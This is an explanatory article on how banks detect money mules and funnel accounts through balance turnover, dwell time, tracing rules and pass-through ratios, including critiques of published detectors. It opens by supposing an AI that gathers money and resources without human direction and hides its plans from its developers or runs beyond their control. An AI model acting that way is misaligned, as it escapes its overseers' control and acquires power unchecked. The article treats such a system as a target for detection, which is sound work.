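# Balance turnover, dwell time and pass-through ratios as signs of automated money movement

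## Money mules, funnel accounts and the question of an AI that accumulates money

One way banks look for money laundering is to measure how soon money leaves a customer's account after it arrives, and how much of it leaves. They hope to catch mostly money mules, whose accounts receive criminal money and pass it on, whether or not the owners know where it came from. Would the same measures reveal an AI system that earned money and reinvested it at once?

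No published study appears to test these signs directly on an AI that accumulates money. Researchers and banks have measured mules, so any conclusion about AI is an extrapolation from those measurements.

An accumulating AI here means an AI system that earns money and reinvests it to gain more resources, without a person directing it. The lack of human direction is the most important part of this definition. A fund's trading program also earns and reinvests, but people set its purpose and can withdraw the profits when they like. An accumulating AI would decide for itself what to spend money on, most likely things that let it do more, such as renting computing power or hiring people.

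Those purchases are the reason to look for such a system in payment data. Even if an AI conceals its plans from its developers or runs on servers they do not control, its payments to ordinary sellers through ordinary banks are entered in records that someone else keeps. Banks already search those records, as the law requires. AI agents appeared in bank accounts in 2026, so the prospect is also less remote than it may sound.

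### From the victim's payment to the cash-out

Money mules receive money taken from fraud victims and move it on "at someone else's direction", according to the US Department of Justice's *Money Mule Initiative*. Some know they are taking part in a crime, while others have answered a job advertisement or think they are helping someone they met online. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, has collected cases of both kinds. *Illicit Financial Flows from Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2023), which FATF produced with Interpol and the Egmont Group of financial intelligence units, describes a shopkeeper in the Philippines who took what she thought was an honest job. Her recruiter promised her a share of every bank transaction she handled. Over six months she handled 83, worth 3.6 million pesos (about €58,000).

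The sequence starts with the victim. *Following the Fraud* (Westmore and Owen, 2025), a paper for the London think tank RUSI, studies authorised push payment fraud, in which a criminal tricks people into sending the money themselves. In Britain, 96% of these frauds in 2024 went through Faster Payments, which moves up to £1 million between bank accounts in real time. FATF reports that criminals sometimes send a small sum first and change the destination if the test fails.

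Once the money reaches the mule's account, the mule sends it on as instructed. Sometimes the criminals do this themselves, using passwords, cards and security tokens the mule has given them. In the next stage, called layering, the money passes through a series of other accounts, often at different banks and in different countries, so that investigators have to go to each institution for its records.

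The last step is the cash-out, when the money leaves the banking system as banknotes, cryptocurrency or goods for resale. In a Chinese case from March 2023, impostors persuaded a company accountant to transfer 7.8 million yuan (just under €1 million) to two corporate accounts. The money then went to 26 secondary accounts, and from those into cash, payment platforms, gold and fuel cards.

### Why the money moves fast

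In practice, a bank transfer may still be reversed until the money is out of reach. The FBI's *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process* describes what happens when an American victim notices the fraud in time. The victim asks the sending bank to recall the payment and files a complaint with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. An FBI team then alerts the receiving bank and asks it to freeze the account. In 2025 the team handled 3,574 domestic cases this way, and banks froze $507 million of the $833 million lost, or 61%.

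The criminal will probably lose whatever is still in the mule's account when the freeze request arrives. Money that has moved on is harder to catch, though the FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026) also describes requests to freeze "second hop" accounts when the team learns of them. Mules do not always move the money in time. In August 2025, home buyers wired more than $449,000 to a fraudster posing as their attorneys, and the full amount was still in the account when the FBI's request reached the bank. In another case, the owner of the receiving account was the victim of a separate scam and had been told to send $1 million on to Hong Kong.

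According to FATF, rapid-response programmes like the FBI's work best within 24 to 72 hours of the fraudulent payment. The best evidence on how much money is still in a mule's account by then comes from Westmore and Owen, who obtained Lloyds Bank data on £7.2 million that left known mule accounts over eight weeks in the summer of 2024. By value, nearly 28% of what the mules received left within 15 minutes, and a further 25% left within the hour. Less than 15% remained after a day.

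This figure and the FBI's 61% describe very different payments, so comparing them doesn't show that American mules are slower. The FBI's domestic cases average about $233,000 each and include only frauds reported soon enough for the team to act. The average Faster Payment out of the Lloyds mule accounts was £532.

The Lloyds figures come from one bank, which also funded the research, and they cover only accounts the bank had already identified as mule accounts. If Lloyds found some of those accounts because they emptied quickly, the sample will overstate how quickly mule accounts in general are emptied. Westmore and Owen treat their analysis as a starting point for further work, which seems right given these limits.

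Only 57% of the outgoing money in the data went by Faster Payments. Nearly a fifth was spent by debit card, much of it on food, drink and taxis, and a tenth was withdrawn as cash, so a measure that counted only bank transfers would miss a good deal. About 60% of the mule accounts were more than a year old. Checks on new customers do little to catch an account that was used legitimately before a criminal began using it, so the bank has to monitor its activity.

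The time available for that is shrinking. FATF's *Cyber-Enabled Fraud* (2026) warns that instant payments allow proceeds to move before anyone can detect or stop them, and FATF's revised standards now require countries to be able to suspend payments and freeze funds quickly. Faster freezing presumably gives criminals a reason to move money faster still, or to withdraw it in ways that banks watch less closely. Westmore and Owen expect the use of debit cards to grow for that reason.

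### Funnel accounts

An account is a funnel account because of its pattern of deposits and withdrawals, whether it belongs to a mule, a company or a willing gang member. *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (2014), from the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), defines a funnel account as an individual or business account in one area that receives multiple cash deposits, often below the amount that banks must report, and from which someone withdraws the funds in a different area "with little time elapsing between the deposits and withdrawals".

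In FinCEN's example, a produce company in Southern California has an account that receives cash deposits below the American reporting threshold of $10,000. The deposits are made at branches in Chicago, Indianapolis and Minneapolis, where the company does no business. The money then goes by wire to a textile manufacturer in China. Drug gangs used accounts like this to pay for goods, which they shipped abroad and sold for local currency.

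The definition gives no figure for "little time", so each bank must choose its own. Most of the rest of the definition concerns cash and geography. An AI that earned its money online would not need strangers to deposit cash at distant branches, so only the rapid withdrawal of funds would still apply. FinCEN would not want a bank to act on that sign alone. Its 2014 guidance tells banks to consider signs together and compare them with what they expect of the customer, and FinCEN (2025) repeated the warning in an advisory on Chinese money-laundering networks.

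### Alerts, reports and errors

Transaction monitoring is a bank's automated search of payments for activity that staff should review. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the US bank examiners' manual, describes software that applies rules to deposits, withdrawals and transfers, or compares an account with its own past and with similar accounts. Activity that breaks a rule raises an alert, and a staff member uses what the bank knows about the customer to decide whether the activity has an innocent explanation. If it seems to have none, the bank files a suspicious activity report with the authorities. Banks must report transactions totalling $5,000 or more that may involve laundering, have no apparent lawful purpose or do not fit the customer. Banks surveyed for the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017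 and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, roughly one for every 25 alerts.

A detector's measured performance depends on which errors one counts. A hypothetical bank has 100,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to mules. Its detector flags 80 of the mule accounts and 999 of the 99,900 innocent ones.

- **Recall** is the share of the accounts sought that the detector flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%.
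- **The false-alarm rate** is the share of innocent accounts that it flags: 999 out of 99,900, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged accounts that are what the detector was looking for: 80 out of 1,079, or about 7%.

This detector flags only one in a hundred innocent accounts, but about thirteen of every fourteen accounts it flags are innocent because mules are rare. If the bank had 10 mule accounts instead of 100, the same detector would flag 8 of them along with about 1,000 innocent accounts, and precision would fall below 1%.

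The same arithmetic applies to AIs that accumulate money. Nobody knows how many exist, if any, but they are presumably much rarer than mules. A detector could flag every one of them and still flag far more innocent customers.

### Three meanings of velocity

People who work on payments often call the speed of money through an account its "velocity", but economists and fraud teams also use the word for other things. Economists define the velocity of money as total spending in an economy divided by the stock of money. If people spend £300 billion in a year and the money stock is £100 billion, velocity is 3, meaning that each pound was spent three times on average. This figure describes a whole country, so it can't be used to identify a particular account.

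Fraud teams usually use "velocity" to mean the number of transactions in a given period. For example, a velocity check counts the payments a card or account has made in an hour, because a thief with a stolen card tends to use it many times before the owner notices.

An account's balance turnover is the money that leaves it in a period divided by its average balance in that period. This measure can give the opposite result to the fraud team's count of payments. Someone who makes a dozen £5 purchases in an hour from a £2,000 balance may well trip a velocity check, though the £60 is only 3% of the balance. Another account holds £100, receives £5,000, sends out £4,900 forty minutes later and then sits idle for the rest of the month. No count would pick up its one outgoing payment, but its average balance over the month is less than £210, so the balance has turned over more than 20 times. The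 money that passed through has a dwell time of 40 minutes, and the pass-through ratio, money out divided by money in, is 98%.

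## Balance turnover and dwell time

The account in the last example turned its balance over more than 20 times in a month. That is about a day per turn, yet the £4,900 left after only 40 minutes. Both figures are correct, but they differ because the account also held one or two hundred pounds all month, which counts towards its average balance.

A bank can calculate turnover from totals it already has. Dwell time is closer to what the bank wants to know, but to measure it directly, the bank has to decide which of the pounds in an account left with each payment.

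### From turnover to dwell time

Balance turnover over a window is

*turnover = money out ÷ average balance*

where the balance is an average over time. Take an account that is empty at midnight, receives $3,000 at nine every morning and sends all of it out at one in the afternoon. It holds $3,000 for four hours a day and nothing for the other twenty, so its average balance is $500. Over 30 days $90,000 leaves, and $90,000 divided by $500 is 180. Over a single day the turnover of the same account is 6, so the figure means nothing without its window.

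Dividing the window by the turnover gives the average dwell time:

*average dwell time = window ÷ turnover = window × average balance ÷ money out*

Thirty days divided by 180 is a sixth of a day, or four hours, which is how long the money stayed. The division works because the balance over time and the stays of the money passing through add up to the same number of dollar-days, where one dollar-day is one dollar held for one day. An average balance of $500 over 30 days is 15,000 dollar-days, and dividing that by the $90,000 that passed through gives a sixth of a day per dollar. This is Little's law from queueing theory, which links the number of customers in a shop to how often they arrive and how long they stay.

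The result is exact if the account is empty at both ends of the window. Otherwise, some of the dollar-days belong to money that arrived before the window or had not left by its end. These errors roughly cancel in a steady state, where money arrives and leaves at an even pace and the owner's habits do not change. Outside a steady state, the formula can be very misleading. If someone opens an account with a $10,000 inheritance and spends $100 in the first month, turnover is about 0.01, which implies a dwell time of about eight years even though the account is only 30 days old.

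Wang and Qiu's *The Velocity of Money in a Life-Cycle Model* provides a benchmark for an ordinary household. If people are paid at regular intervals and spend the money evenly until it runs out, the average dwell time is half the interval. A worker paid monthly therefore has a dwell time of about 15 days and a turnover of 2 a month, even if they spend it all. The account that forwards $3,000 a day has a turnover 90 times as high.

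The theory behind the inverse relation uses ideas from statistical physics. In *The Circulation of Money and Holding Time Distribution*, Wang, Ding and Zhang defined the holding time of money, here called dwell time, as the interval between receiving it and spending it. They showed that in a steady state, velocity equals the average of one divided by the holding time. This is consistent with one divided by the average dwell time because the two averages cover different sets of dollars.

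If $100 enters an account every hour, and $50 of it leaves after one hour and the other $50 after 99 hours, the dollars that leave have stayed for 50 hours on average. But the account holds $5,000 at any moment, of which $4,950 is money that stays 99 hours, so the average total stay of the dollars now in the account is 98 hours. Turnover matches the 50-hour figure, since $100 an hour out of $5,000 is one turn every 50 hours. Wang and colleagues average over the dollars in the account, but their formula also gives one turn every 50 hours. A bank that estimated turnover from the average total stay of the dollars in a balance snapshot would conclude that the account is about half as fast as it is.

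### Money that never moves

If the account that forwards $3,000 a day also holds $9,500 that never moves, its average balance is $10,000. Turnover falls from 180 to 9 and the implied dwell time rises to 3.3 days, although the payments are the same and the forwarded money still stays for four hours. The table shows how the figures change with the size of the idle sum.

| Money that never moves | Average balance | Turnover in 30 days | Implied dwell time |
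|---|---|---|---|
| None | $500 | 180 | 4 hours |
| $500 | $1,000 | 90 | 8 hours |
| $2,500 | $3,000 | 30 | 1 day |
| $9,500 | $10,000 | 9 | 3.3 days |
| $44,500 | $45,000 | 2 | 15 days |

The owner would have to leave $44,500 in the account, about half of what passes through it in a month, to lower its turnover to the wage earner's level of 2. Few mules have that much, and a criminal who supplied it would risk having the bank freeze it. Disguising an account this way is therefore expensive, and the cost grows with the amount of money moved.

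A large reserve can hide rapid forwarding even when nobody intends it to. A company with $1 million in reserve could forward $90,000 a month within minutes of receiving it and have a turnover below 0.1. The opposite error, where ordinary spending looks like automated forwarding, is probably more common. Someone with no savings who pays the rent and sends money to relatives on payday will have a low average balance and a high turnover.

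### Which dollar left?

Measuring dwell time only for the money that moves would solve the problem of idle balances. But the bank would have to identify which money moved, and an account balance is a single total that doesn't distinguish one dollar from another.

Spensley (2023), in the *Stanford Law Review*, shows how hard it is to trace mixed money with the case of a doctor who keeps $30,000 of legal savings in the same account as his profits from illegal gambling. When he withdraws $30,000 in cash, prosecutors cannot prove that it is the gambling money, because it could just as well have come from his savings.

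A tracing rule decides by convention which money a payment uses. Under first-in-first-out, the oldest money in the account leaves first, and under last-in-first-out, the newest does. Under proportional mixing, each payment draws on every deposit in proportion to how much of it remains in the account. For example, an account might receive $1,000 on day 0 and another $1,000 on day 10, then send out $1,000 an hour after the second deposit.

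| Tracing rule | Dwell time of the $1,000 that left | $3,000 a day in and out, with $9,500 idle |
|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out | 10 days and 1 hour | 3.3 days on average |
| Last-in-first-out | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Proportional mixing | 5 days and 1 hour on average | 3.3 days on average |

The right-hand column applies the rules to the account with idle money after some weeks of the same activity. Under first-in-first-out, each day's $3,000 leaves only after $9,500 of older money has left. Under mixing, the account holds $12,500 when the afternoon payment goes out, so only 24% of the morning's deposit leaves that day and the rest leaves over the following days. Only last-in-first-out gives the four-hour dwell time.

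Mattsson (2019), in *Networks of monetary flow at native resolution*, describes two rules for matching money that leaves an account to earlier deposits. Last-in-first-out treats the account as a stack, so the newest money leaves first. Under this rule, someone who deposits $100 and promptly pays a $100 bill has used that deposit, whether the account holds another $10 or $10,000. Mixing treats the account as a pool, so the result depends on the earlier balance, and an analyst who does not know the opening balance has to estimate it.

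Last-in-first-out therefore looks like the better choice for finding mules. But it pairs each payment with whatever happened to arrive just before, so ordinary payments can look like forwarding. This happens when a customer's wages arrive on Friday morning and the rent goes out at noon. In a shop's account, where customers' payments arrive all day, almost any payment to a supplier will seem to use money that is minutes old.

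The choice of rule matters less for averages because it only affects how the total dwell time is divided among the payments. Suppose the remaining $1,000 in the two-deposit example leaves on day 20. First-in-first-out now gives two dwell times of about ten days, while last-in-first-out gives one of an hour and one of twenty days. The average over the whole $2,000 is just over ten days under either rule, and under mixing, because the number of dollar-days depends only on the balance.

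This may be why researchers who study averages worry little about the choice of rule. *Money in Motion* (Kraner, Pennella and colleagues, 2025), a study of tokens on the Ethereum blockchain, uses last-in-first-out and reports that earlier tests of the other two rules found negligible differences in velocity. A bank judging a single payment cannot rely on that result, because the answers in the two-deposit example differ by a factor of 241.

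Bitcoin and similar cryptocurrencies avoid the problem because each payment refers to the earlier payment whose coins it spends, so the public record shows how long those coins were idle. In *MicroVelocity*, Campajola, D'Errico and Tessone (2022) used such records from Litecoin, Dogecoin, Monacoin and Feathercoin to measure holding times without a tracing rule. They still had to guess which addresses belonged to the same owner. Coins in these systems must be spent whole, so the payer usually sends the excess back to an address of their own as change. Counting that change as a payment to someone else would overstate the owner's activity.

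Unspent coins have no final holding time, a problem Campajola and colleagues left to later research. The same problem affects bank accounts. Every completed dwell time in a three-day-old account is three days or less, even if the owner later holds money for longer. A bank that looked only at completed dwell times would judge new accounts to be fast just because they are new.

Courts, by contrast, use tracing rules to decide who gets the money. One appeals court called tracing an "equitable substitute for the impossibility of specific identification". The law firm Cozen O'Connor's *A Taxonomy of Tracing Rules* lists four methods that American civil courts commonly accept for mixed accounts. Three are the rules above, with mixing called pro rata distribution. The fourth, the lowest intermediate balance rule, limits a claim to the smallest balance the account has held since the disputed money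 arrived.

In forfeiture cases the rule can favour the government. The opinion in *United States v. Contents in Account No. Xxx-Xxxxxx-Xx* describes how, in 1986, a federal appeals court adapted the lowest intermediate balance rule into "drugs-in, last out", which treats tainted money as the last to leave. If the day-10 deposit in the example came from drug sales, then under this rule the drug money is still in the account and the government can seize it. Under last-in-first-out, the same bank statement would mean that the drug money left within the hour. The court is looking for money it can recover, while a monitoring team is looking for signs of forwarding, so they have good reason to use different rules.

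Others need to be able to follow whichever rule an investigator uses. In 2024 the English High Court held that fraud victims can use methods other than first-in-first-out to trace their money, according to Stewarts' *High Court confirms viability of tracing and other claims against crypto exchanges*. The claimant's tracing claim still failed because the court could not tell what method his expert had used.

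### Two speeds for one currency

Mattsson, Luedtke and Takes (2022), in *Inverse estimation of the transfer velocity of money*, measured how much difference idle money made in Sarafu, a digital currency that the Kenyan nonprofit Grassroots Economics runs for poor communities. People pay each other in Sarafu by mobile phone, and one unit is worth roughly one Kenyan shilling. Users generally could not exchange it for shillings, so nearly all the money stayed inside the system, which recorded every payment.

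The data cover about 400,000 transactions by some 40,000 users between 25 January 2020 and 15 June 2021. Mattsson and colleagues first estimated velocity in the conventional way. Users transferred 302 million Sarafu over 72 weeks, and their combined balance averaged 13.55 million. Dividing the transfers by the average balance and the number of weeks gives 0.31 transfers per unit per week, as if each unit waited a little over three weeks between payments.

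They then measured the waiting times directly. Their software used proportional mixing to trace money from each payment into an account to the payments out of it. Each pair of incoming and outgoing payments gave a holding time, weighted by the amount assigned to that pair. Transferred money had been in users' accounts for 1.4 weeks on average. The inverse is 0.70 transfers a week, more than twice the conventional estimate.

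The estimates differ because the conventional calculation divides by all the Sarafu in existence, including units nobody was using, while measured holding times include only money that somebody eventually transferred. To reconcile the two, Mattsson and colleagues calculated an "effective balance", the amount of money that would produce the observed transfers if all of it moved at 0.70 transfers a week. It came to 5.94 million Sarafu, or 44% of the total, so the other 56% was in effect idle.

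Much of the idle money had probably never moved. Grassroots Economics issued new Sarafu to each new account, and in October 2020 it took back 27% of the currency in less than two days, mostly from inactive accounts. The units it removed had been in the same account for 25 weeks on average, and about 90% of them had never changed hands.

This was close to an experiment on the effect of idle balances. In Nairobi, the operation removed 27% of the Sarafu in users' accounts, yet neither the measured velocity nor the effective balance visibly departed from its trend. A conventional estimate of turnover would have risen by more than a third, even with no change in how people spent, because it would have divided the same transfers by 27% less money.

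A bank could not use the method unchanged to find mules. It works well when the idle money is in idle accounts, because those accounts produce no transfers and so no holding times. In an active account with savings, proportional mixing blends the savings into every payment, which is why the method gave 3.3 days for the account with $9,500 idle. The same software can also apply last-in-first-out, which Mattsson used in her 2019 study.

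Spending old savings causes another difficulty. In October 2020 the effective balance in Kinango Kwale, a rural area, was 10.6 million Sarafu, although accounts there held only 8.4 million on average. Users had begun to spend money they had held for months, and the calculation assigned all those months to October. A bank account whose owner suddenly spends long-held savings would also look slow, even in its busiest month.

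### Cheaper measures and where they fail

Tracing every payment takes a lot of computing, which makes simpler methods attractive. Last-in-first-out tracing took 12 hours and mixing took 48 on the East African mobile money records that Mattsson studied in 2019, which contain more than 300 million transactions.

The simplest substitute for the true average balance is the average of end-of-day balances. If an account receives $3,000 at 9 a.m. each day and empties at 1 p.m., every end-of-day balance is zero, and the turnover formula divides by zero. If the same payments arrive at 10 p.m. and leave at 2 a.m., the money still stays for four hours, but each end-of-day balance is $3,000. Turnover over 30 days is then about 30, and the implied dwell time is one day. The owner could therefore change the result by changing the time of the transfers.

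This error is small when an account holds a large idle balance. With an idle $9,500 in the daytime account, end-of-day balances give a turnover of 9.5 instead of 9. Turnover calculated from end-of-day balances is therefore least accurate for nearly empty accounts that money passes through within the day, and many mule accounts are of this kind.

Another shortcut is to compare the dates of incoming and outgoing payments. In *MPOCryptoML*, Samadi, Dong and Xia (2025) include such a score in a system for detecting cryptocurrency laundering. For each account, they measure the time between the first and last incoming payments and the time between the first and last outgoing payments. The score is the absolute difference between the two, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the accounts in the data. They interpret a low score as the quick turnaround of a laundering intermediary, and a high score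 as a sign that the owner held or delayed the money.

This calculation leaves out the time between money arriving and leaving. An account that receives money from 1 to 3 January and sends it on from 1 to 3 June has two spreads of two days. Their difference is zero, the fastest possible score, although the money stayed for five months. An account with one payment in and one payment out has two spreads of zero, so it also scores as fast, even if the payments are ten years apart. Such cases are unlikely to be rare, because Elliptic++, the Bitcoin dataset that Samadi and colleagues use, contains only 1.15 transfers per account on average.

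The score can also miss a mule account. A mule who forwards every payment within minutes for ten days has nearly equal incoming and outgoing spreads, so the account scores as fast. If the mule uses the same account to buy a coffee three months later, the outgoing spread grows from ten days to about a hundred, and the account looks like one whose owner holds on to money.

Samadi and colleagues report good results for the whole system, including 95% precision and 94% recall on Elliptic++, but they did not test the timing score by itself, so these results are little evidence of how well it works. The system combines the timing score with a score that compares amounts in with amounts out, and with a measure of each account's links to accounts that only send money. A statistical model trained on known cases then weights the timing and amount scores, and a low timing score does not necessarily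 count as suspicious. When Samadi and colleagues used the two scores without that model, the result on Elliptic++ fell from 94.2% to 69.1%.

Wang and Qiu use a better shortcut. They calculate the average holding time as the average date of outgoing payments minus the average date of incoming payments, with each payment weighted by its amount. This gives five months for the January-to-June account, and buying one cup of coffee barely changes the result. The method needs no tracing rule and very little computing.

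The formula works only if the money going out is the money that came in. A customer who pays a $2,000 bill from savings on day 5 and receives $2,000 in wages on day 25 gets a dwell time of minus 20 days. The formula suits accounts that start and finish nearly empty, so it would probably work better on a newly opened mule account than on an old one with savings in it. Because the result is an average, a few large payments that stay for weeks can hide many small ones that leave within minutes.

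### What counts as fast when payments are instant

When transfers between banks took days, money rarely left an account within an hour of arriving. With instant payments, anyone can receive money and spend it within a minute. Some of the best evidence on how quickly ordinary people do this comes from Mattsson's 2019 study of mobile money, where transfers were already instant. The study used a provider's records of more than 5 million users over ten months in 2016 and 2017.

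| Use of a cash deposit | Median time until the money left the system | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Paying a bill | 16 minutes | 27 hours |
| Withdrawing it again as cash | 10 hours | 83 hours |
| Sending it to someone who withdraws it | 28 hours | 127 hours |

Half of the deposits that East African users spent on bills had left the system after about 16 minutes. The British mule accounts in the Lloyds data took longer to lose half of their money. These figures are not strictly comparable, because Mattsson counted each deposit equally and Lloyds counted by value. Bill payments also used under 7% of cash deposits. Even so, many people put money into an account precisely because they are about to spend it, so a short dwell time alone is weak evidence of crime.

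The average is also a poor summary of the bill payments. Their average dwell time is about a hundred times their median, because a few deposits stayed for days or weeks before their owners used them. Turnover can give only the average. For accounts like these, measuring the share of the money that leaves within 15 minutes, an hour and a day, as the Lloyds analysis did, would be more informative, though this again requires a tracing rule.

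Some of the shopkeepers in Mattsson's data who took deposits for the provider also appeared to be cheating, by splitting deposits into small amounts to collect more commission. Most of the money in these schemes came and went within a day, which was slower than a typical bill payment, so selecting accounts by speed alone would have flagged customers paying their bills instead. Mattsson identified the group by the pattern of deposits and withdrawals among the shopkeepers. She confirmed the finding with other signs, such as deposit sizes just above the steps in the commission scale and earnings of more than twice the fees the shopkeepers brought in.

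Instant payments also create a problem for turnover. If $5,000 stays in an otherwise empty account for one minute, turnover over 30 days is 43,200. If it stays for ten minutes, turnover is 4,320, though few people would call the second account ten times less suspicious. Because small differences in timing produce large differences in the ratio when the average balance is close to zero, a bank would do better to cap the ratio or use dwell time directly. It would also need the time of each payment, not just the date, since a rule that counts in whole days treats one minute and ten hours alike.

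Some quick spending happens by chance. In Wang and Qiu's model, which treats spending as random, a household that holds money for ten days on average still spends about a tenth of it within a day of receiving it. A bank can therefore infer very little from one quick payment.

Normal turnover also depends on the account's owner and their circumstances. Between January 2020 and June 2021, Sarafu changed hands 1.41 times a week in Nairobi and 0.36 times a week in Kinango Kwale. The Nairobi rate rose from below one to above three a week in April 2020, as many people in the city's informal settlements lost their income because of pandemic restrictions. A fixed limit on turnover would have flagged people whose money moved faster because they were short of it.

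Cryptocurrency accounts differ just as widely. De Collibus, Campajola and Tessone (2025), in *The microvelocity of money in Ethereum*, found that velocity is very unequal across accounts, and that owners' behaviour explains this better than their wealth alone. Kraner and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of users accounted for the vast majority of velocity in the tokens they studied, and think these users were probably institutions and automated financial services. *Modeling financial transactions via random walks on temporal networks* (Mattsson, Cellerini and colleagues, 2026) presents a model, fitted to data from a small digital currency, in which people's readiness to spend also affects the size of payments.

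Comparing an account's dwell time with its own history and with similar accounts therefore makes more sense than using a fixed number of hours. Most of the mule accounts in the Lloyds data were old enough for the bank to have that history. If wages used to stay in an account for two weeks and deposits now leave within ten minutes, the account's use has changed, even if ten minutes is normal for another customer.

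## Pass-through ratio

Idle money distorts an account's turnover, and its dwell time depends on a tracing rule. The pass-through ratio avoids both problems because it ignores the balance:

*pass-through ratio = money out ÷ money in*

The pass-through ratio divides the money leaving an account by the money entering it over the same window. An account that receives and forwards $3,000 a day has a ratio of 1, whether it holds nothing else or another $44,500 in savings. To lower the ratio, the owner would have to leave some of the incoming money in the account, where it could be frozen.

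### Two forms of the ratio

A customer who receives $2,000 in wages and buys an $8,000 car from savings has an outflow-to-inflow ratio of 4, although at most $2,000 can have passed through the account. Dividing the smaller total by the larger gives 0.25 instead. This symmetrical form lies between 0 and 1 and reaches 1 only when the totals are equal. *An Interpretable Approach to Money Laundering Detection in Transaction Graphs* (Climaco, 2026) uses it to compare single payments. The paper divides the difference between the two amounts by the larger amount and subtracts the result from one, which gives the same value.

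Other researchers use similar measures. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* (2026) includes an index of the asymmetry between cash paid in and cash taken out. In *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, Ahmad and Deodhar (2026) describe accounts week by week using the "credit share", presumably incoming money as a share of all money moved. This would be one half when money in equals money out.

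Samadi and colleagues think launderers deliberately match an account's incoming and outgoing totals so that it looks balanced. *FlowScope* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2020) gives a simpler reason, that a bank can freeze any money left in the account. The second explanation seems more likely, since few honest customers have totals that match to the dollar, so an exact match would make the account stand out.

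The pass-through ratio compares totals without matching individual payments, so it needs no tracing rule. Equal totals therefore do not prove that the same money came in and went out. A customer who pays a bill from savings and later receives the same amount in wages has a ratio of exactly 1, even though the wages could not have funded the bill.

### Why the ratio needs a window

Suppose a worker receives $3,000 on the first of the month and spends it evenly over 30 days. A mule receives $3,000 at the same time, forwards $2,700 within 40 minutes and keeps the other 10% as a cut.

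| Time since the money arrived | Worker's ratio | Mule's ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | Almost 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 day | 0.03 | 0.9 |
| 7 days | 0.23 | 0.9 |
| 30 days | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Over 30 days the worker looks more like a conduit than the mule does. This is a general problem with long windows. Money out equals money in plus the opening balance minus the closing balance, so

*pass-through ratio = 1 + (opening balance − closing balance) ÷ money in*

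As the window grows, total money in keeps rising, but most people's balances do not, so the change in balance becomes a smaller fraction of money in. The pass-through ratio therefore approaches 1 for anyone who eventually spends what they earn and stays below 1 only for people who save steadily.

A short window separates the worker from the mule but misses slower mules. Nearly half of the money in the Lloyds mule accounts was still there after an hour, so a rule that required a ratio of 0.9 within that hour would presumably have missed many of the accounts. Waiting a day would catch more, but most of the money would be gone by then.

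The start of the window matters too. If $5,000 arrives at 10:55 and leaves at 11:05, a bank that calculates the ratio for each clock hour gets 0 for the first hour. For the second, it has to divide by zero, or gets 0 again if it uses the symmetrical form. Measuring the window back from each payment avoids this. *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money* counts and totals each account's transactions over the hour, day and week before the payment it is scoring.

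### What could have passed through

A ratio gives no idea of scale. An account that receives and forwards $10 has the same ratio as one that receives and forwards $10 million. FlowScope, the method that Li and colleagues published in 2020, measures forwarding in money instead. The smaller of an account's two totals is the most that could have flowed through it. From this FlowScope subtracts a penalty for the difference between the totals:

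*score = smaller total − 4 × (larger total − smaller total)*

An account that receives $10,000 and forwards all of it scores $10,000. If it forwards $9,000, the score is $5,000, and if it forwards $8,000, the score is zero. The score is therefore positive only when the symmetrical ratio is above 0.8. Li and colleagues chose the multiplier of 4 on the assumption that launderers can afford to leave behind at most a quarter of what they forward.

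FlowScope looks for groups of accounts rather than individual mules. It divides accounts into those that mostly send money into the bank, those inside the bank that may pass it on, and those that mostly receive money from the bank. A group's score is the sum of its middle accounts' scores divided by the total number of accounts in the group. The software starts with every account, removes the one that contributes least, recalculates the score and repeats. It then reports the highest-scoring group it found.

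Li and colleagues tested this on a week of transfers from an anonymous Chinese bank in August 2017. The bank had identified one laundering group with 4 source accounts, 12 middle accounts and 2 destinations. One of the middle accounts had received about 452 million yuan and forwarded almost all of it. FlowScope was the only method tested that identified exactly the right accounts. But it did not use the timing of payments within the week, so money that arrived on Monday and left on Sunday counted as much as money that left within minutes.

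*CubeFlow* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) divides the data into time slices, 20 minutes long for the Chinese bank, and calculates the flow and the penalty separately for each account in each slice. With the default settings, the formula is the FlowScope score divided by five, so an account still has to forward more than 80% of the money it receives to score above zero, but now it has to do so within the slice.

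Fixed slices have the same problem as clock hours. A mule who receives $10,000 just before a slice ends and forwards it just afterwards is penalized heavily in both slices, so the search will tend to discard the mule. Longer slices make this less likely but also let in accounts that forward money more slowly. For a set of Czech bank records, Sun, Zhang and colleagues used three-day slices, which are long enough for many people to receive their wages and pay their rent from them.

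Sun, Zhang and colleagues inserted artificial laundering groups of different sizes into the Czech records and measured accuracy across all of them on a scale from 0 to 1. CubeFlow scored between 0.94 and 0.97, depending on the mix of accounts, and the next best method scored between 0.64 and 0.73. However, each artificial mule received and forwarded almost equal amounts, and all of its payments fell within one slice, so the test laundering had the features that CubeFlow is designed to detect. FlowScope was not among the methods compared, so the results do not show how much the time slices helped.

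Both methods add up money, so large operations score higher. A mule who forwards only a few hundred pounds at a time, as in the Lloyds data, would add very little to a group's score.

### MonLAD's count of emptied accounts

*MonLAD* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2022) follows each account continuously and counts how often it fills up and empties again.

For every account, MonLAD keeps a running residual, which is all the money received so far minus all the money sent. It starts at zero because the true opening balance is unknown, so it can become negative if the owner spends earlier savings. The method then applies these rules to each payment:

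1. When an incoming payment lifts the residual more than 10,000 above its previous low point, the account starts waiting to be emptied. (Sun, Feng and colleagues do not name the currency, but it is presumably yuan.)
2. While the account is waiting, MonLAD counts each incoming payment, including the one that started the wait.
3. When an outgoing payment brings the residual more than 10,000 below its peak and to within 10,000 of the old low point, the account has reached a "balanced state". MonLAD adds one to the number of balanced states and adds the waiting payments to a running total.
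4. The residual at that moment becomes the new low point, and the process starts again.

The table follows an account through two such cycles.

| Payment | Residual | State | Balanced states so far | Incoming payments counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 in | 30,000 | Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| 20,000 in | 50,000 | Waiting | 0 | 0 |
| 45,000 out | 5,000 | Balanced | 1 | 2 |
| 60,000 in | 65,000 | Waiting | 1 | 2 |
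| 60,000 out | 5,000 | Balanced | 2 | 3 |

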